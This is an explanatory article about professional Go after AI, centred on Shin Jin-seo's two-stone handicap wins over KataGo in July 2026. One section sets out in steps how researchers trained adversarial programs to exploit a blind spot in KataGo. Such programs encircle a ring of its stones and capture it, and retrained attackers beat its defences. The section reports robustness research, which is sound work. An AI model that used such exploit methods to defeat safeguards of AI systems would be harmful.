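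One of the profession's main worries is that few young people play. Programs did not cause this, since the audience was already old when Lee played AlphaGo. In March 2016 The Korea Times reported claims that 5 to 10 percent of Koreans played regularly, "especially retirees". The Go Magic essay recalls that Koreans in their twenties and thirties already thought Go old-fashioned, hard to learn and extremely dull, and its author still hardly ever meets a player of his own age. These are impressions, without figures by age group over time, so we can't tell whether AlphaGo slowed the decline or sped it up.

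### Making a living

Professional Go has survived AI. People still pay to see humans compete, and Chang's interviewees still had their jobs, but he worries about the kind of job that remains. He asks whether professionals should be content to become assistants to AI as long as they receive a salary, and whether a job is only a source of income or also of pride. A Go Magic writer is less troubled, writing that a decade later players "are still playing Go as they always have".

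The effect on income is harder to judge, because players talk much more about pride than about money. Teachers may have lost some work, since a strong amateur who once paid a professional to review his games can now use KataGo for free. Beginners and children probably still need a teacher, because a win rate means little to someone who doesn't yet see why a group is dead. Professionals who make their living teaching adults of near-professional strength would therefore be the most likely to lose income, and the best players, who have prize money and sponsors, the least likely.

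People in the Go world told Chang that Google retired AlphaGo and moved on to predicting the structure of proteins because there is no money in Go. Google said it wanted to work on scientific problems. The players' explanation may be partly a joke, but it suggests that they never expected the company to share their interest in the game for long.

Published accounts may leave out the people who lost the most. Chang included former professionals, but active and famous players get most of the attention, and those still playing have by definition found some way to live with programs. Players who quietly took another job have little reason to give interviews. On the other hand, journalists favor stories about sad champions, and Ke's tears received more attention than the players who went home and studied the new openings.

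Even less is known about what trainees gained and lost, since hardly anyone seems to have asked them. Those close to the age limit in March 2016, like Jo Min-soo, had only months to replace the openings they had learned since childhood. Some may have qualified because a Go program helped them catch up, and others may have failed because their rivals learned faster.

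## Can the best professional now beat a superhuman program?

Nobody expects a professional to beat a superhuman program in an ordinary even game. With a two-stone handicap in every game, Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo by two games to one in Seoul in July 2026. An American amateur had beaten KataGo without a handicap in 2023, with a strategy that exploited a gap in what the program had learned. Both results qualify Lee Sedol's statement that AI "cannot be defeated", though neither shows that people have caught up.

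### The terms

The best-of-three match took place on 17, 19 and 21 July at Korea Economic Daily TV's studio. Go Magic's course on the games, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), explains that the organisers gave Shin two stones and far more time because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms.

| | Shin | KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| Handicap | Two stones | None |
| Komi | None | Half a point, to rule out a tie |
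| Time | Five hours, then 30 seconds of overtime | At most 20 seconds a move |
| Thinking during the opponent's turn | Yes | No |

The organisers also left KataGo's handicap mode off, as Nate Morse told Lantz in August. KataGo's developers created this mode by having copies of the program play each other with unequal amounts of search, for example 800 simulated continuations a move against 50. The copy with more search learned which complications the other would get wrong. In a handicap game, the mode makes KataGo play as if its opponent were the copy with less search, so it takes risks that it would otherwise avoid. Without the mode, KataGo plays as if its opponent were equally strong, which puts it at a disadvantage when it starts far behind a weaker player.

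The prize was unusually large for three games of Go. On 1 July, Lee Ha-young (2026) put it at 300 million won and a car in *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*. The Chinese news site Guancha, citing the Korean agency Yonhap, reported afterwards that Shin had received 250 million won, including his playing fee, and a Genesis G90. The amount may have been lower because he lost a game.

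### 17 July: an odd first move

KataGo's first stone approached one of Shin's corners from the fourth line with three empty points in between, which is further away than players normally start. Morse, who still can't explain the move, thought KataGo must be in handicap mode, since such a move is extremely unlikely without it.

The move upset Shin, who said afterwards that he could not control his state of mind. As Morse retells it, Shin took the move as a sign that KataGo would try to exploit him instead of playing its best, and he became too defensive. He then felt he had to make up for this, so he went into the centre and started a fight. Shin resigned after 245 moves, as Lee Bok-jin (2026) reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* ("Ten years after Lee Sedol… the AI wall that even Shin Jin-seo could not get over").

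Shin had hoped to win all three games. After this one, he thought that winning even one would be difficult.

### 19 July: filling the corner

A Go player with a large lead wants the game to end, which happens when the board is full. The stronger player can't gain any more in areas that both sides have settled. In the second game, Shin therefore opened with the flying knife, a joseki long enough to fill a whole corner.

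The flying knife is normally a risky choice for the weaker player, but Shin had learned it at home from KataGo. In the lower right corner he played the program's answers from memory, so he got through a complicated fight without losing ground. Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) also says the plan was to use a large joseki to reduce the open area of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up.

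Morse told Lantz that KataGo had expected the fight to be hard for Shin. This can't be literally true, because KataGo has no information about who its opponent is. A better explanation might be that the program learned to evaluate positions from games against itself, in which complicated fights sometimes went wrong for the side that was ahead. KataGo therefore gives a player who is 18 points behind slightly better chances in a complicated corner than in a simple one. Those estimates don't account for an opponent who already knows the correct replies.

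The corner didn't decide the game. KataGo attacked in the middle of the board, and at one point Shin thought he would lose. He told himself to calm down and found the right move. Yangcheng Evening News points out that a person playing a program is also at a psychological disadvantage. When KataGo starts a fight or leaves a weak group alone, its opponent usually assumes the program has already worked out what comes next.

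Shin survived, played the endgame accurately and won by 4.5 points after four hours and 50 minutes. Korean newspapers report 290 moves, and Yangcheng Evening News reports 299. At 20 seconds a move, KataGo could have used at most about 50 minutes, so Shin must have spent roughly four hours thinking.

Cheon (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, calls Shin Jinseo the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, though with two handicap stones. The word "official" matters because professionals often play programs casually. Lee Sedol had beaten another program, HanDol, with two handicap stones in 2019.

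### 21 July: a quiet game

KataGo opened the third game normally, and Shin avoided a fight. At move 80 he began an attack that gave him a large framework from the top of the board to the centre, and most of it became territory. He counted the score repeatedly during the endgame and won by 11.5 points in 221 moves, which Cheon called a complete victory.

Morse thinks Shin gave up some of his lead on purpose. If one move keeps an 18-point lead in a messy position and another leaves 16 points in a simple one, a human player may well be safer with 16. It is hard to know how many points each simplification loses, since the player will also lose others without noticing. Morse also thinks Shin calculated sequences better than KataGo in all three games, but lost points because he judged less accurately which of two good results was better.

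Shin said he had played his own Go rather than imitating AI, and that he would like to try less favourable terms next time, according to Edaily's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026).

Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, an essay on AI and work, goes further and argues that Shin won by entirely giving up his habit of playing KataGo's moves, though it grants that studying the program helped him. But in the second game he protected his lead with a sequence he had memorised from KataGo, so he hadn't given up the habit entirely. He seems to have chosen when to use the program's answers according to his own style.

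### What two stones are worth

Two handicap stones give Black only one extra move, because Black would have gone first anyway. The effect is the same as White passing on its first turn. Going first is worth about 7 points and a pass at the start loses about 14, so Black should be about 21 points ahead, or 20.5 after the half-point komi. Estimates for this match are slightly lower. Yangcheng Evening News gives about 17 points, Morse 18 to 18.5, and Guancha 18.5.

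Guancha adds that Shin's win rate at the start was 99 percent. That figure applies only if Black plays as well as KataGo. According to Yonhap, Korean professionals thought even a single win for Shin would be a success.

Subtracting the final margin from 18.5 gives the number of points Shin lost during each game:

| Game | Result | Points lost by Shin | Average per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resigned | Probably more than 18.5 | – |
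| 2 | Won by 4.5 | 14 | About 0.10 |
| 3 | Won by 11.5 | 7 | About 0.06 |

These are net figures, since any points KataGo lost would have gone to Shin, but they are still remarkably small. A mistake of a tenth of a point is far too small for a person to see on the board, and Morse says that people usually lose to programs by playing a long series of moves that are each very slightly worse than the best one.

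### Could Shin hold an even game?

Morse raised the possibility that Shin could have kept the third game close as Black with no handicap stones and no komi, since Shin lost only 7 points in that game and Black's first move is worth about 7. But Morse called the idea absurd and said he didn't really believe it.

If the idea were right, Shin still would not have an even game. The table shows what the results would have been if he had lost the same number of points from other starting positions.

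| Terms, with Shin as Black | Lead at the start | After losing 7 points | After losing 14 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stones, half a point of komi | 18.5 | Wins by 11.5 | Wins by 4.5 |
| No stones, no komi | About 7 | About even | Loses by 7 |
| No stones, normal komi | About 0 | Loses by 7 | Loses by 14 |

Judging by his best game, Shin would lose an even game by about seven points, a clear defeat by professional standards.

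A rough calculation suggests he might win an even game against KataGo about one time in 20. This assumes that the points he loses vary from game to game in a bell curve, with an average of about 13 and a standard deviation of 8. The average comes from the three games, counting the first as a loss of exactly 18.5 points. The standard deviation is invented but plausible.

Even that estimate is probably too generous to Shin. He probably lost more than 18.5 points in the first game. The calculation also assumes that he could play an even game the way he played these games, and he couldn't. With a lead he can give up two points to avoid a fight, but in an even game that would put him two points behind. Sooner or later he would have to start the kind of fight that lost him the first game. KataGo would presumably also get more than 20 seconds a move in an even match.

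Shin gave up some of the 7 points deliberately to make the rest of the game easier, so he may play better than the number suggests. Without a lead, though, he would have had to play a harder game.

According to Live in the Future, the gap between Shin and KataGo shrank over the three games from more than 18 points to about 14 and then 7 as Shin stopped fighting. This link is plausible and agrees with what Shin says about his own games. But it rests on only three games, and in the second he did fight, late in the middle game, and survived. The essay says that testing the idea would take about 30 games.

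### FineArt's record

FineArt, another program, made by the Chinese company Tencent, plays professionals on the FoxGo server and gives them two stones. Morse estimates that it wins about 90 percent of these games, slightly fewer against the best players and more against an average professional. When it loses, it is usually by half a point or 1.5 points, so he found a margin of 11.5 points astonishing.

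With only a 10 percent chance of winning each game against KataGo, Shin would have won at least two out of three about once in 36 matches. So he was probably doing better than professionals usually do against FineArt. Several things may explain this. He is much stronger than the average professional. He also had five hours for each game, whereas players on FoxGo get about a minute a move and have no prize to play for. And KataGo was playing without its handicap mode.

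Morse suspects that the last point mattered a lot. People who followed the second game at home with their own copies of KataGo, and gave the program more time to search, found different moves for White during the big fight. He thinks KataGo might have won that game with handicap mode on.

Shin noticed the same weakness when playing against the program. "AI's weakness is that it is too perfect," he told The Korea Economic Daily, as quoted by Live in the Future, explaining that it does not gamble when it is behind. AlphaGo did gamble when it fell behind in game 4 in 2016. KataGo gives some weight to the score as well as to winning, which can favor a narrow loss over risking a large one for a small chance of victory.

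### The missing handicap

Many readers probably learned of the match from headlines that left out the two-stone handicap. Seoul Shinmun's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026) announced on 19 July that Shin was the first human to break through the wall of KataGo, though the summary underneath mentioned the handicap. In September, PC Gamer's headline for *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* added "in 3-hour match", although the second game alone took nearly five hours.

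The two-stone handicap would have fitted in a headline. Guancha's begins with it, and Cheon's of 19 July mentions it. A reader who isn't told about the handicap would naturally suppose that Shin had reversed the results of 2016 and 2017, when Lee and Ke Jie lost their matches against AlphaGo on even terms.

"First human" is also wrong if it covers unofficial games, because an amateur had beaten KataGo many times three years earlier.

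### KataGo's blind spot

In 2022 researchers including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave tested whether a superhuman program had weaknesses that normal opponents never find. They trained a second program against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarded it only for beating that copy, not for playing good Go. Their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, reports that the second program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

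The attacking program was not a strong player. It used moves that even a middling human player could counter, according to *Champion Model Is No Go*, a summary of the research. It beat KataGo because it steered the game towards one kind of position that KataGo evaluates badly:

1. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring around it.
2. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, and plays elsewhere in between to keep KataGo occupied.
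3. KataGo continues to treat the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and the attacker captures the whole chain.

Such positions rarely arose when KataGo played itself, so it had little chance to learn from them. People handle them easily because counting the empty points next to a chain is one of the first things a beginner learns.

People could also learn the attack. In February 2023, Choi Seung-woo reported in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* that Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur and member of the research team, had won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. Pelrine said he had played large, slow moves to distract the program and that an intermediate amateur could learn the method. According to Choi, Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR AI, told the Financial Times that the weakness had been "surprisingly easy" to find, although the search took more than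 a million games between programs.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on such positions. Morse says the well-known attack no longer works and had nothing to do with Shin's wins. He also says fans wanted to see Shin play KataGo properly anyway.

The developers may not have removed the underlying weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but when the researchers trained a new attacker against each defended program, it found a way to win, usually with another version of the ring. KataGo has had two more years of training since then, so the results may not apply to the version Shin played. Morse, too, believes that many other weak spots exist, though most are probably harder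 for people to understand.

This is a reason to be cautious about estimates of how close KataGo is to perfect play. Morse puts the gap at no more than 14 points, or one full stone, partly because KataGo can barely beat itself or other top programs. But two copies with the same blind spot would also play close games, because neither would exploit it. KataGo's games against itself showed little sign of the ring before the researchers looked for it.

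### Was Lee right?

Lee's November 2019 remark was about even games, presumably ones in which both sides play good Go. On that reading he was right then and, as far as anyone knows, still is. Shin apparently agrees. Live in the Future quotes him saying "it is impossible to beat AI on even terms at this point", but doesn't say where he said it.

Taken literally, Lee's statement was wrong, because Pelrine won 14 games against a program that could beat any professional in the world. A player can beat a program wherever its training has left a gap, much as Lee did against AlphaGo with move 78 of their fourth game. But Pelrine's method would have been little comfort to Lee, who wanted to be the best at Go, because exploiting a single gap doesn't make someone the better player. Lee later felt that he had cheated with move 78.

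Shin's match offers players like Lee more. It can't make a person the strongest player in the world, but it gives the best professional an opponent he can lose to, learn from and beat four days later by playing well. A handicap also shifts the question from whether people can beat programs to how many points they need to do so, a number that can change.

The sponsors intend to hold the match every year. Morse has heard that next time they may keep Shin's two-stone handicap but let KataGo search during his turn and use its handicap mode. If he wins again, they might try a game with no handicap stones and no komi.
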